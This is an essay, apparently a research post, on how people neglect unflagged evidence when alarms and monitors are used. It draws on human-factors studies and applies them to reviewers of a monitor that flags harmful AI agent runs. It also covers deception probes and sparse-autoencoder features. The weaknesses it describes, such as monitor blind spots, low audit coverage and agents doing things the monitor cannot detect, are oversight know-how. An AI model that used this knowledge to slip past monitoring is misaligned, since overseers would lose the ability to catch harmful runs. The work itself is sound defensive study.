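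Dratsch also recommends making users feel accountable for their decisions. Mosier and colleagues had tried this with their pilots, and it did not significantly change their performance. The pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful pilots to begin with.

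## What happens when too many signals are called critical

If operators neglect evidence that isn't flagged, designers can lower the threshold so that more of it is flagged, but the extra false alarms mean that operators learn less from each flag. If the threshold drops far enough, operators may start to ignore the flags too.

### A looser threshold for the 10,000 runs

The next table shows what would happen to the 10,000 agent runs, 100 of them harmful, if the company moved its monitor's threshold in either direction. It assumes that the scores of harmful and harmless runs follow two overlapping bell curves of the same width, which is the usual starting point in signal detection theory.

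| | Stricter | Original | Looser |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Harmful runs flagged | 73 | 90 | 98 |
| Harmless runs flagged | 99 | 495 | 1,980 |
| Share of flags that are right | 42% | 15% | 4.7% |
| Harmful runs left unflagged | 27 | 10 | 2 |
| Hours to read every flagged run | 14 | 49 | 173 |

The looser threshold leaves two harmful runs unflagged instead of ten. To find the extra eight, reviewers have to open 1,493 more runs, which takes almost 16 hours for each harmful run found. That is still five times better than picking at random from the runs the original monitor leaves unflagged.

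But the looser threshold helps only if reviewers keep opening the flagged runs. If they open all of them and recognise 95% of the harmful ones, they catch 85.5 harmful runs with the original threshold and 93.1 with the looser one. They lose that gain if the extra false alarms lead them to skip more than 8% of the flagged runs at random.

Reviewers with time for only 585 runs would do much worse with the looser threshold. They could open every run flagged at the original threshold but only 28% of those flagged at the looser one, and if they chose at random, they would catch about 26 harmful runs. They could avoid this loss if the monitor scored its alarms and they opened the highest-scoring runs first.

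### Crying wolf

After many false alarms, people often respond to new ones slowly or not at all. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, and it could also affect people whose AI agents keep asking them for permission. Manzey and colleagues studied the effect in four experiments with 256 students in total.

The students supervised a simulated chemical plant in which about six containers a minute passed a control station. A red light meant the alarm system had detected a defect, and a green light meant it had not. Students had five seconds to send each container back for rework or let it pass. They also had to do sums to order chemicals.

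The alarm system detected 80% of defective containers and raised false alarms for 40% of good ones. The researchers varied the share of defective containers from about 5% to 82% across groups, so that red lights were right 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. After a practice session, they showed students how often the alarm system was right and wrong.

In one experiment, 56 students had no way to check the alarms. Of the 21 whose alarms were right 70% or 90% of the time, 16 responded to nearly all. Of the 35 whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine in ten, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all.

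If most alarms were false, students in this experiment scored best by ignoring all of them. They gained two points for a correct decision and lost two for a wrong one, whether they had missed a defect or reworked a good container. Ignoring the alarms also left them more time for the sums. Students who responded to some alarms scored worse because they could not tell which ones were real.

In a real plant, missing an event usually costs more than responding to a false alarm, so it can be right to respond even to an alarm that is probably false, as in the reactor scenario. If a miss costs *k* times as much, an operator who can't check an alarm should respond whenever

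$$\text{PPV}>\frac{1}{1+k}$$

The same rule applies to reviewers deciding whether to open a flagged run. With the looser threshold, 4.7% of flags are correct, so opening a flagged run is worthwhile if missing a harmful run would be more than about 20 times as bad as reading a harmless one.

### When operators can check the alarm

Manzey and colleagues gave 80 other students a way to check the alarms. Students could find out for certain whether the container was defective by opening a heat image of it. This took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't order chemicals.

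In the experiment with checks, the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine in ten alarms were false, students checked most of them and made the right decision on 98%. No one in the two groups with the least reliable alarms ignored more than 90% of them. But checking took time from the students' other work. In groups whose alarms were right half the time or less, students placed an average of 61 correct orders, compared with 75 in the experiment without checks.

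Another 60 students had to spend about 14 seconds on each check, and they checked only slightly less often. A heavier workload made a bigger difference. When a further 60 students had a third task to do, three of the 12 whose alarms were least reliable ignored more than 90% of their alarms.

The workload also affected how often students checked containers with a green light, the unflagged cases here. When 93% of green lights were right, students with two tasks checked about 40% of them, but students with three tasks checked about 9%. The busier students still checked red lights more often than they ignored them or responded directly.

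A busy operator who has to check many false alarms could neglect unflagged evidence for the same reason. But the experiments don't test this directly, because the extra work came from another task. They also varied how common defects were without changing the alarm threshold. If designers lowered the threshold, a green light would become more reliable, so operators would have less reason to check it.

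Manzey and colleagues found no clear sign that false alarms alone changed how much students relied on green lights. They note that some other experiments did find this effect.

### More alarms or more irrelevant ones

When designers lower a threshold, flags arrive more often and a smaller share of them matter. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton, Harrison and colleagues tested these two changes separately. They had 45 people sort alarm messages on a screen into four kinds of target and a category for everything else. Participants also compared pairs of rotated figures when they had time.

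The researchers divided the participants into nine groups of five. The share of target messages was 2%, 6% or 10%, and a new message appeared every one, four or eight seconds. The share of targets had no measurable effect on how well people detected them, but people performed worse when messages appeared every second than at either of the slower rates.

This result is compatible with the cry-wolf effect because these participants had to sort every message and could tell from its wording whether it was a target. They had no reason to suspect that a target message was false. In the chemical-plant experiments, a red light could be wrong, which gave students a reason to ignore it. Irrelevant messages may therefore do little harm if people have time to read them all and can recognise the important ones. With only five people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate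 effect of changing the share of targets.

Stanton and colleagues also question whether removing alarms helps operators. They describe a 1989 study by Sanquist and Fujita in which an advanced display removed 80% of the alarms and coloured the rest by urgency. Operators who used it took more control actions and needed longer to bring the situation under control than operators with a conventional display. Stanton and colleagues suggest that alarms that need no response can still help operators follow what the plant is doing. If designers remove them, operators have to search for that information themselves.

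### How process plants ration the critical label

Alarm floods, in which alarms arrive faster than operators can assess them, have contributed to serious industrial accidents. In 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. *Enhancing Alarm Prioritization in the Alarm Management Lifecycle* (Parsa, Hassall and Naderpour, 2021) reports that two operators there received more than 275 alarms in under 11 minutes. Explosions at a gas plant in Longford, Australia, killed two people in 1998. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) reports that operators there routinely ignored alarms, which numbered 300 to 400 a day.

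Two documents guide most plants' efforts to prevent this: ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, and EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. Both treat an alarm as a request for the operator to act. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from the British safety regulator HSE, likewise states that every alarm should have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. Many alarms have fallen short of this. Stanton and colleagues cite a study in which only 7% of alarms led operators to act.

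Plants then give each remaining alarm a priority. According to Parsa and colleagues, they often base it on how severe the consequences would be and how quickly the operator must respond. The most common method, according to NIH's *Alarm Management* (2022), combines the two in a grid. For example, a rising temperature that could cause an explosion within five minutes would get a high priority, while a blocked filter that would slightly reduce production tomorrow would get a low one.

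The grid puts a rare but disastrous fault near the top, whereas the rule that minimizes average search time would leave it unhighlighted. But the grid doesn't account for how often the alarm is right, so operators can ignore an alarm that the plant has correctly given a high priority, because it is usually false.

An alarm's priority can affect whether staff learn of a problem in time. *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* (2025) describes a physics laboratory where critical alarms alert staff at any hour. Non-critical alarms alert them only during business hours, so staff would normally not hear about one from Friday night until Monday morning. Engineers in such a system have good reason to call an alarm critical when they are unsure, but the label stops being useful if they do this too often.

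To keep plants from calling too many alarms critical, the guidance recommends that about 5% of alarms have high priority, 15% medium and 80% low. exida's *Get your priorities (distribution) straight* cites the principle in ISA-18.2 that plants should use higher priorities less often. Suppose that two in every 100 alarms are urgent and that both get a high priority. If the plant gives five of the 100 a high priority, 40% of its high-priority alarms are urgent, but if it gives 35 a high priority, fewer than 6% are.

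Many plants have come closer to the second case. The Energy Institute compares the recommended figures with figures from industry:

| | Recommended | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | 1 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Peak alarms per ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |
| Share with high priority | 5% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

All three industries have the same share of high-priority alarms, so 35% may be a pooled or rough figure. The numbers also date from 2011 or earlier. But Hills found a similar tendency in a dissertation on companies' alarm records, where high-priority alarms averaged about 25% to 30% of alarms, five to six times the standard share.

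Emerson, which makes control systems, publishes limits beyond which a plant should act to bring its alarms back to these targets. They include high-priority alarms making up more than 15% of the alarms that go off, and more than ten alarms going off in over 5% of ten-minute periods. The first limit is based on alarms that go off, rather than alarms configured, because a plant could configure few high-priority alarms and still have one that sounds all day.

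### Testing the limit of ten alarms

EEMUA's guidance from 1999 aimed for less than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation and described two as manageable. After a disturbance, it described fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes as manageable and more than 20 as hard to cope with. ISA-18.2 uses similar values. (EEMUA published a fourth edition of its guide, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), and may have revised the figures.)

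The limit of ten alarms in ten minutes is plausible. Parsa and colleagues cite studies in which operators needed about 49 seconds to respond to an alarm. At that rate, ten alarms would take just over eight minutes, leaving little time to look at anything else.

The Center for Operator Performance, a group of plant companies and control-system vendors, commissioned Louisiana State University to test these limits. *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, a Chemical Processing article by two people involved in the work, describes the results. Students using a pipeline simulator dealt with one, two, five, ten or 20 alarms in ten minutes. Their response times did not differ between one and ten alarms but were longer at 20. Grouping the alarms by priority reduced the delay. At 20 alarms, students responded faster to high-priority alarms by spending less time on low-priority ones.

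Refinery operators and pipeline controllers then worked for an hour at higher rates, with the recommended shares of each priority.

| | 15 alarms per ten minutes | 30 alarms per ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per alarm | 19 s | almost 26 s |
| Total for ten minutes of alarms | 4.8 min | about 13 min |
| Unanswered alarms build up | No | Yes |

The totals in the table are valid only if the times measure work on each alarm and don't include waiting. In that case, a queue formed at 30 alarms because each ten minutes brought about 13 minutes of work. The professionals still responded to high- and medium-priority alarms in about the same time by giving less time to the low-priority ones.

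Chemical Processing concludes that the official limits are conservative, and that seems fair for operators who only have to answer alarms. Operators in a real plant also have to monitor the process, adjust it and talk to colleagues. The tests measured how fast people answered alarms but not whether they noticed problems that had no alarm. If operators behave like the busy students in Manzey and colleagues' experiment, we would expect them to cut back first on checking for those problems.

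Grouping the alarms helped the professionals less than the students. This may be because a third of the students' alarms had high priority, compared with 5% of the professionals'. At 30 alarms in ten minutes, a professional saw one or two high-priority alarms, while a student who received ten alarms saw three or four. When very few alarms have high priority, operators may not need much help finding them.

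### Three Mile Island and the safety parameter display

Nuclear plants show how difficult it is to choose a few critical signals. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve in the cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania opened and failed to close, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. Operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light only showed whether the valve was receiving power to open.

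The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and that the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Operators concentrated on the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates pressure in the cooling system. Their training had emphasised the danger of filling it completely. The falling pressure indicated that the system was losing water, but the operators cut back the emergency cooling water because the level was high, and about half of the reactor core melted.

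The alarm flood was part of the problem. Operators had also learned to treat one reading as especially important, and they relied on it even when other evidence contradicted it. Fewer alarms might have helped them notice the pressure, but they would still have had to give it enough weight.

After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to install a safety parameter display system, which shows a small set of critical variables in one place so that operators can quickly judge whether the plant is safe. The variables cover the nuclear reaction, the cooling of the core, the integrity of the cooling system, radioactivity and the condition of the containment building.

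Such a display could encourage operators to neglect the other instruments, or leave them helpless if it failed. The Commission's 1982 requirements, in Supplement 1 to NUREG-0737, address the second risk. They describe the display as an addition to the normal control-room instruments, and call for procedures for assessing the plant's safety with and without it. They also state that operators should be trained to respond to accidents in both conditions.

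FirstEnergy's operators might have benefited from similar training, since they did not know how to tell that their alarms had stopped. But practising without the display doesn't necessarily prepare operators for trouble in a variable that a working display doesn't show. They would also need to practise finding such faults with the display working.

### Nuclear crews with fewer alarms

*The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2000) tested different ways of reducing alarms. Six two-person crews of professional operators handled faults in a realistic simulator in Norway. Each crew completed 16 trials, one simple and one complex scenario with each of eight alarm systems.

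The systems differed in three ways:

- Alarms appeared on tiles in fixed places, on tiles with a list of messages, or within the diagrams of the plant.
- The system either showed all alarms, removed nuisance alarms (a reduction of about 50%), or also removed redundant ones (about 75%).
- The less important alarms were either hidden until the operators asked for them or shown on a separate screen. The researchers called the second option dynamic prioritisation.

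Every crew detected the faults and handled them effectively. The alarm systems had few significant effects on the state of the plant or on the crews' actions, workload or situation awareness. The effects that did appear mostly depended on the scenario's complexity.

The researchers concluded that the effects were small because all the alarm systems were well designed and crews could adapt by getting information in other ways. That is plausible, since the simulator had a full set of instruments and the operators already knew the plant. But with only six crews, the experiment could have missed moderate differences.

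The operators clearly wanted the greatest reduction in alarms, and they preferred hiding the less important ones to dynamic prioritisation. They said the low-priority list contained little useful information, and worried that someone might be distracted by it or read the wrong list. But they still wanted access to the hidden alarms so they could confirm what had happened.

These results suggest that a plant can remove many alarms without harming its operators' performance, but they don't show what happens when the system hides an important one. In all the scenarios, the operators identified no important information that the system had removed, so they had little opportunity to make that kind of omission error.

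More recent experiments also found that people like help with alarms, but provide little evidence that it improves performance. *Using Eye-tracking to Acknowledge Attended Alarms* (Herdt, 2021) tested 24 people who watched for alarms while keeping another reading within limits. When a participant had already looked at a reading that was heading for an alarm, the system could make that alarm quieter and less conspicuous. Participants liked this but did not control the other reading any better.

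Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, compared plain alarms with alarms coloured by priority. They divided 92 people, mostly chemical-engineering students, into four equal groups to run a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had plain alarms and paper procedures. The other three had prioritised alarms. Two of these also had on-screen procedures, and one of those two had advice from an AI system as well.

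Comparing the two groups with paper procedures is the clearest test of alarm priority, since the other groups also had different support. People with prioritised alarms and paper procedures rated the procedures slightly more helpful than the other groups. Their ratings of the alarm priorities also stayed consistent across the three faults they handled, one of which caused an alarm flood. These ratings are opinions about the support, so we can't use them to judge whether people noticed more.

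In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) later used the simulator's logs to measure responses such as how quickly people acted and how many alarms they silenced. They describe the prioritisation as filtering out non-critical alarms, whereas the 2024 paper describes colouring them. The difference matters for neglect because operators can still read an alarm in a low-priority colour but have to look for one that the system has removed.

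## Displays, procedures and training that protect unflagged evidence

Cutting the number of alarms frees some of an operator's time, but the operator may not spend it on unflagged evidence. Designers can also change when flags appear and what information they show, and managers can train operators or have someone check a sample of the unflagged cases.

### Searching before the flags appear

If flags appear only after operators have examined the evidence, they can't distract from that first examination. In breast screening, US rules require radiologists to examine a mammogram before they see any computer-aided detection (CAD) marks. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, compared this order with showing the marks from the start and with letting people ask for them.

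In each of two experiments, about 20 students learned what the cancers looked like and then judged 1,000 mammograms under each condition. Kunar had pasted a cancer into 100 of them. A red box marked 60 of the cancers correctly, was in the wrong place for another 20, and was absent for the last 20. A quarter of the healthy images also had a box.

In one experiment, students first answered without marks and could then ask to see the marks and answer again. In the other, they always saw the marks after their first answer. Both groups also did the task with the marks on the screen from the start.

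| | Marks from the start | Marks after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on request: cancers missed | 26% | 32% |
| Marks on request: false alarms | 30% | 17% |
| Marks always shown: cancers missed | 29% | 21% |
| Marks always shown: correctly marked cancers missed | 6% | 11% |

Students who had the choice asked for the marks on only 34% of images, so they missed cancers that the marks would have shown them. They also raised fewer false alarms, probably because they saw fewer wrong marks. On the images where they asked, they missed about as many cancers as when the marks were shown from the start. Kunar notes that radiologists in an earlier study by Hupse and colleagues also made limited use of prompts available on request.

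Students who always saw the marks after their first answer missed fewer cancers overall, with no significant change in false alarms. The improvement came from images where the mark was in the wrong place. The timing made no significant difference for cancers with no mark, so delaying the marks seems to protect people better from misleading flags than from missing ones.

It isn't clear why it worked. The students' second answer took about half a second, compared with 1.3 seconds for the first, so they did not search the image again when the marks appeared. Kunar suggests that a wrong mark sometimes convinced students they had overlooked a cancer, so they changed their answer to "present", which was correct only because there was a cancer elsewhere in the image. The students did not have to say where the cancer was, so these answers counted as detections. A clinic would still recall the woman,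 but its doctors might examine the wrong part of the breast.

The delay also made students miss more of the correctly marked cancers, perhaps because they were reluctant to change their first answer. Whether that cost is acceptable depends on how accurate the marks are. If the overall rates cover all 100 cancers, the delay lost three of the 60 correctly marked ones and saved 11 of the other 40. With a better aid and the same effects, it would stop paying once the aid correctly marked about 85% of cancers. (If Kunar's overall rates instead give the three kinds of cancer image equal weight, the limit is about 74%.)

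Du-Crow and colleagues object that people who know the marks are coming may rely on them to catch what they miss. Their eye tracking showed that people covered less of the image in the first search than when they had no aid. Kunar replies that students missed fewer cancers when the marks came later than when they were shown from the start. But neither of those experiments included a condition without an aid, so the students' first search may still have been worse than if no marks were coming.

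### Telling people that the flags can be wrong

A warning is easier to add than a new display. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) tested warnings in three experiments with 40 people each. As before, red boxes correctly marked 60% of the cancers.

In the first experiment, half the participants read that the marks greatly help people find cancers, and the other half read that the marks could cause them to miss a cancer. The two groups showed no measurable difference in misses or false alarms.

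Kunar and Watson then made the instructions much stronger. They told one group that the marks were accurate and asked that group to use them. They told the other group that the marks were often incorrect and that it should ignore them. The next table compares the two groups' results.

| | Cancer in 50% of images | Cancer in 10% of images |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, wrong mark | Fewer | Fewer |
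| Cancers missed, mark in the wrong place | Fewer | No significant difference |
| Cancers missed, no mark | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Cancers missed, correct mark | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The strong warning helped people reject wrong marks on healthy images, but it did not help them find cancers that had no mark. There is only weak evidence that it helped when the mark was in the wrong place, and that benefit disappeared when cancers were rarer, as they are in real screening.

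The warning doesn't seem to have made people search for longer. When half the images contained a cancer, participants with the strong warning responded in 1.6 seconds on average, and the others in 1.7. A warning of this kind may change how people judge a flag without keeping them from ending their search too early.

Kunar and Watson also did not test a group with neutral instructions. Some of the difference may have arisen because encouraging people to use the marks made them do worse than they would have if they had read nothing about them.

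The strong warning was accurate, since 245 of the 305 marks in the experiment with rarer cancers were wrong, mostly because they were on healthy images. Participants still missed fewer cancers when a mark was correct and raised more false alarms when it was wrong, so the instruction to ignore the marks did not fully work. A hospital would also find it hard to justify buying an aid and then telling its radiologists to ignore it.

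### Leaving the unflagged cases without a label

A system can also show its result as text beside the image. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) tested four versions of such a message on 152 people, with a separate group for each version. Everyone judged 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer. The system classified 20 of those 30 as suspicious, along with 90 of the 270 healthy images.

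| Group | Message when the system suspected cancer | Message when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Cancer Present" | None |
| B | "Cancer Likely" | None |
| C | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| D | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

Group A missed the fewest cancers, and the four groups raised about the same number of false alarms. Overall, people missed more cancers when every image had a message than when only the suspicious ones did.

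The message "Cancer Absent" gave people no more information than a blank space would have, because in both cases 10 of the 190 images without a suspected cancer contained one. But people were less willing to report a cancer in these images when every image had a message, which fits a raised threshold for reporting. Designers can avoid this simply by flagging the suspicious cases and putting no reassuring label on the others.

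One benefit of a reassuring label is that it shows the system has checked the case. FirstEnergy's operators had no such sign when their alarms stopped working. A designer could provide that sign with a single indicator of when the system last processed new data. Operators would then know that the monitor was running without having to read "safe" on thousands of cases.

Patterson and Kunar's comparison doesn't show how many extra misses each message caused, because the four groups took part in separate experiments and no group worked without an aid. Patterson and Kunar also could not explain why group B, unlike group D, missed more cancers when the message appeared than when it didn't.

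### Flags that show how likely an event is

A likelihood alarm has several levels that show how probable an event is, whereas an ordinary alarm is either on or off. For example, a plant could use a red light when a leak is probable and an amber one when it is only possible.

In the example of 10,000 agent runs, the company could combine the three thresholds it has considered and give each run one of four grades:

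| Grade | Harmful runs | Harmless runs | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 73 | 99 | 42% |
| Medium | 17 | 396 | 4.1% |
| Low | 8 | 1,485 | 0.5% |
| No flag | 2 | 7,920 | 0.03% |

A single alarm at the original threshold doesn't distinguish high runs from medium ones, so reviewers know only that about 15% of flagged runs are harmful. A reviewer with 25 hours can open 300 runs. If the reviewer picked them at random from the flagged runs, about 46 would be harmful. With the grades, the reviewer could open all the high runs and use the remaining time on medium ones, which would bring the number of harmful runs opened to about 78.

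Grading also helps reviewers find harmful runs that a single alarm leaves unflagged. Eight of these ten runs are in the low grade, where a run is about 21 times as likely to be harmful as one with no flag. Reviewers who have finished the high and medium runs can therefore turn to the low-grade runs next. But opening a low-grade run is worthwhile only if missing a harmful run would be at least 186 times as bad as reading a harmless one.

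People seem able to use this kind of information, as Skitka's students did with reliability figures and mammogram readers did with larger CAD prompts.

A message containing the word "likely" is not a likelihood alarm if it is the same for every suspicious image, as it was in Patterson and Kunar's system. Only 18% of the images that system flagged contained a cancer. The "likely" wording reduced the difference in how people treated flagged and unflagged images, but people were worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue with it than with "Cancer Present".

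A low grade could also have the same effect as "Cancer Absent". The pipeline controllers who had too many alarms gave the low-priority ones less time. Reviewers might do the same with 1,493 low-grade runs and so neglect evidence that the system had flagged.

### Knives next to a false bomb alarm

At airports, software analyzes X-ray images of cabin bags and puts a red frame around anything that might be an explosive. This is a direct cue, because it shows where the suspected object is. An indirect cue, like Patterson and Kunar's messages, indicates only that something in the bag or image is suspicious. It can't draw attention to the wrong place, but it doesn't help anyone find the object.

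Direct cues for one kind of threat can make people miss another. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, had professional screeners from an international airport judge 534 bags, each within 15 seconds. Some bags contained a bomb, a gun or a knife. The software marked 75% of the bombs and also put 32 frames where there was no bomb.

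The researchers analysed the results of 99 screeners in three groups, which differed only in which bags had the 32 wrong frames. In one group, the wrong frames were all on harmless bags. In another, they were all on bags with a gun or a knife outside the frame. In the third, half were on harmless bags and half on bags with a gun or a knife.

Screeners found about 8 percentage points fewer knives when wrong frames appeared on bags with weapons. The effect on guns, which are easier to spot, was smaller and less consistent. The groups took about the same time to respond, so the screeners do not seem to have missed the knives because they finished sooner.

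The average may understate the effect on bags with a frame. In the group with the most misplaced frames, only 16 of the 32 knives were in such bags. If these screeners detected the other 16 knives as well as the other screeners did, their detection of knives in framed bags fell by about 16 percentage points.

The mixed group did no better at finding knives, although only a quarter of its knives were in bags with a misplaced frame. Huegli and colleagues suggest screeners who saw wrong frames only on bags with weapons may have learned to look for another object whenever a frame was wrong. Screeners in the mixed group could not use this rule, and screeners at an airport could not either, because most wrong frames there would be on harmless bags.

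Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every bag with an alarm to a second check, whatever the screener thinks of the marked object. Screeners would still look for guns, knives and bombs in the image. They would no longer decide whether to clear the alarm, so that decision could not end the inspection of the bag.

False alarms would add work at the checkpoint. Current multi-view systems raise them on 6% to 20% of harmless bags, which would mean 60 to 200 needless checks per thousand. Huegli and colleagues expect newer scanners to reduce the false alarm rate to below 5%. The type of check also matters, because a second screener may search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives, and a trace test would not find a knife.

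This procedure would also allow an airport to use indirect cues. If every bag with an alarm gets a full search, the first screener doesn't need to see the frame. Huegli and colleagues did not test this, and their experiment had neither a group without frames nor a group given a simple message. Patterson and Kunar's results suggest that hiding the frame would not remove all the neglect, because people still relied on messages that didn't point to any part of the image.

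### Training and a second crew member

Skitka tested three remedies at once in the simulated cockpit. All 144 students had the aid, and they worked either alone or as a pilot and co-pilot. Half saw the "Verify" prompt, which did not help, and each received one of three kinds of training. As in her earlier experiment, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

| What students learned before the flights | Wrong instructions followed, of six |
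|---|---|
| They could check the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| They must check the aid's instructions | 3.31 |
| They must check, and people tend to make omission and commission errors with such aids | 2.59 |

Learning about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the usual instructions, but had no effect on omission errors. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events regardless of training. The version of the study that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000 shows the same pattern.

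The difference makes sense because a student who remembers the training can check the gauge when the aid announces a problem. When the aid announces nothing, the student has no cue to remember the training and has to keep looking at every gauge throughout the flight. Even for commission errors, the training was only a partial remedy, since students who received it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

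A second crew member did not reduce either kind of error. Students missed 31% of the unannounced events on average. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event less than 10% of the time. The pairs missed events far more often than that, perhaps because each person left the checking to the other or because both relied on the same aid. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work on.

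NASA ran a related simulator study with professional pilots in crews of two. Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem for these crews, but the study had no pilots working alone for comparison.

Two people can do better when both have to examine the evidence. Kunar describes earlier work in which pairs who searched the same mammogram missed fewer cancers, whether they worked together or in separate rooms. A company that wants a second reviewer to catch unflagged evidence should therefore give that person the raw log and ask for a separate decision, which would double the reading time.

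Practising with an aid that fails might teach people more than being told about its errors. In the space-capsule experiment, students who had seen the aid make an early mistake were less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis later. But following a wrong diagnosis is again a commission error, and people can learn more easily from a visibly wrong diagnosis than from an event that nobody notices.

People don't learn about missed events very well from ordinary experience. *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014) describes an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo in which people monitored aircraft displays for three sessions of about 100 minutes, using alarm systems that were 87%, 98% or 99.7% reliable. People with the more reliable systems found fewer of the failures that the alarms missed, and they did not improve with practice. Operators who miss an unflagged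 event often get no sign that it happened, so trainers need to show them afterwards what they missed.

### Checking a random sample of unflagged cases

Training depends on operators remembering to look. A random audit makes looking part of the job, because somebody has to read a fixed number of unflagged cases. Suppose that the company draws 500 different runs at random from the 9,415 that its monitor did not flag, ten of which are harmful. The chance that the sample contains at least one of them is

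$$1-\left(1-\frac{500}{9{,}415}\right)^{10}\approx 42\%$$

Reading the sample takes about 42 hours. If the reviewer recognises only 70% of the harmful runs they read, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 32%. For a 95% chance of sampling at least one harmful run, the company would have to read about 2,400 runs, which would take 200 hours. Random audits are therefore a poor way to catch individual harmful runs.

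They are better at showing that the monitor has got worse. If its sensitivity dropped from 90% to 50%, for example because the agents had begun doing something it was not designed to detect, it would miss 50 harmful runs instead of ten. A sample of 500 would then contain at least one of them about 93% of the time, and more than two on average. The number of flags would fall only from 585 to 545, which the company could easily mistake for ordinary variation.

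If the sample contains no harmful runs, the company can be reasonably confident only that there are no more than about 55 among the unflagged runs, because even with 55 the sample would contain none about 5% of the time. If there were 55, the monitor would be catching 90 of 145 harmful runs, a sensitivity of 62%. The company could get a more precise estimate by combining samples from several batches, as long as neither the agents nor the monitor had changed much.

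A random sample can also reveal harmful runs with very low scores, which may involve a kind of harm that the monitor can't detect at all. If the company instead read 500 runs from just below the threshold, the low-grade ones in the earlier table, it would find 2.7 harmful runs on average, five times as many as in a random sample, but it would learn nothing about those with very low scores. A company could read some runs from just below the threshold and some chosen at random.

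No kind of sampling helps if the reviewer can't recognise the harm, and reviewers are more likely to miss it when harmful runs are rare. Kunar reports that in an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. In a separate pile of unflagged runs, only about one in 942 is harmful.

The company could reduce this problem by mixing the 500 audited runs with the 585 flagged ones and hiding the flags at first. About 8% of the combined runs would be harmful, so reviewers would have a reason to examine each one. They could give a first answer, then see the flag and revise that answer, as Kunar's students did. But hiding the flags would slow reviewers down somewhat, since a flag often shows them which part of a long log to read first.

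Real threats are rare in airport baggage, so airports add false ones. Their software inserts stored pictures of weapons and bombs into the X-ray images of real bags. Together with undercover tests, this raises the share of bags with a threat to about 2% to 4%. Because the airport knows where the false threats are, it can also measure how many its screeners miss. A company could plant harmful runs among its unflagged logs in the same way. If reviewers found 70% of the planted runs, the company could divide the number of real harmful runs they found by 0.7 to estimate how many were in the sample. This works only if the planted runs are about as hard to recognise as the real ones.

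### When remedies compete for the same time

Every remedy that makes people look at more evidence takes time. Alberdi and colleagues describe different ways people can miss an event, which helps explain why a remedy for one can make another worse. If radiologists had to write a justification for every prompt they rejected, they might judge the prompts more carefully but would have less time for the rest of the image.

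The random audit has the same problem. Reviewers who read 585 flagged runs at five minutes each spend 49 hours. If their manager adds 500 unflagged runs but no extra hours, the average time per run falls to 2.7 minutes. At that speed, they may miss harm in both flagged and unflagged runs.

Operators who try to make up for an unreliable alarm can also neglect their other work. Onnasch and colleagues had 65 engineering students watch engine gauges in a flight simulation while doing two other tasks. One group had no alarms, and the other four had alarms that announced between 69% and 94% of the critical events. All four groups with alarms did better on the gauges than the group without, when detections by students and alarms were combined. But students with the least reliable alarm put more effort into dividing their attention and did worse on one of the other tasks.

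Onnasch and colleagues also describe a drone-control experiment by Wickens and colleagues in which the alarm was 60% reliable and its errors were missed events. Participants looked at the monitored task more than people with no alarm did, which took attention from their other tasks, but they still performed worse on the monitored task. Warning operators that an alarm misses many events could likewise draw their attention away from other tasks. If an alarm is this poor, improving or removing it may help more than asking people to compensate.

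Extra time lets radiologists search more of each image, but they still can't recall more women if their clinic can do only a fixed number of retests.

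## Choosing safety flags from inside an AI model

The remedies above concern how people respond to flags, but a system can also flag the wrong signals. An engineer who sets a pressure alarm in a chemical plant knows what the gauge measures, but the developer of an AI monitor may have to choose among thousands of internal signals with no obvious meaning.

### From a model's activity to a flag

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates layer by layer to predict the next word.

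A probe is a simple classifier that developers train on activations. They record the activations for many examples whose answer they know, such as honest and deceptive replies, and find the weights that best separate the two kinds. For a new reply, the probe computes

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* holds the weights, *b* is a constant and *σ* converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. If *p* passes a threshold, the system raises a flag.

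A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature is a direction in the activations, meaning a pattern across the numbers. To name a feature, researchers collect the texts that activate it most and ask a person or another language model what those texts have in common. They might label one feature "passwords". A monitor can use the features as flags directly or feed them into a probe.

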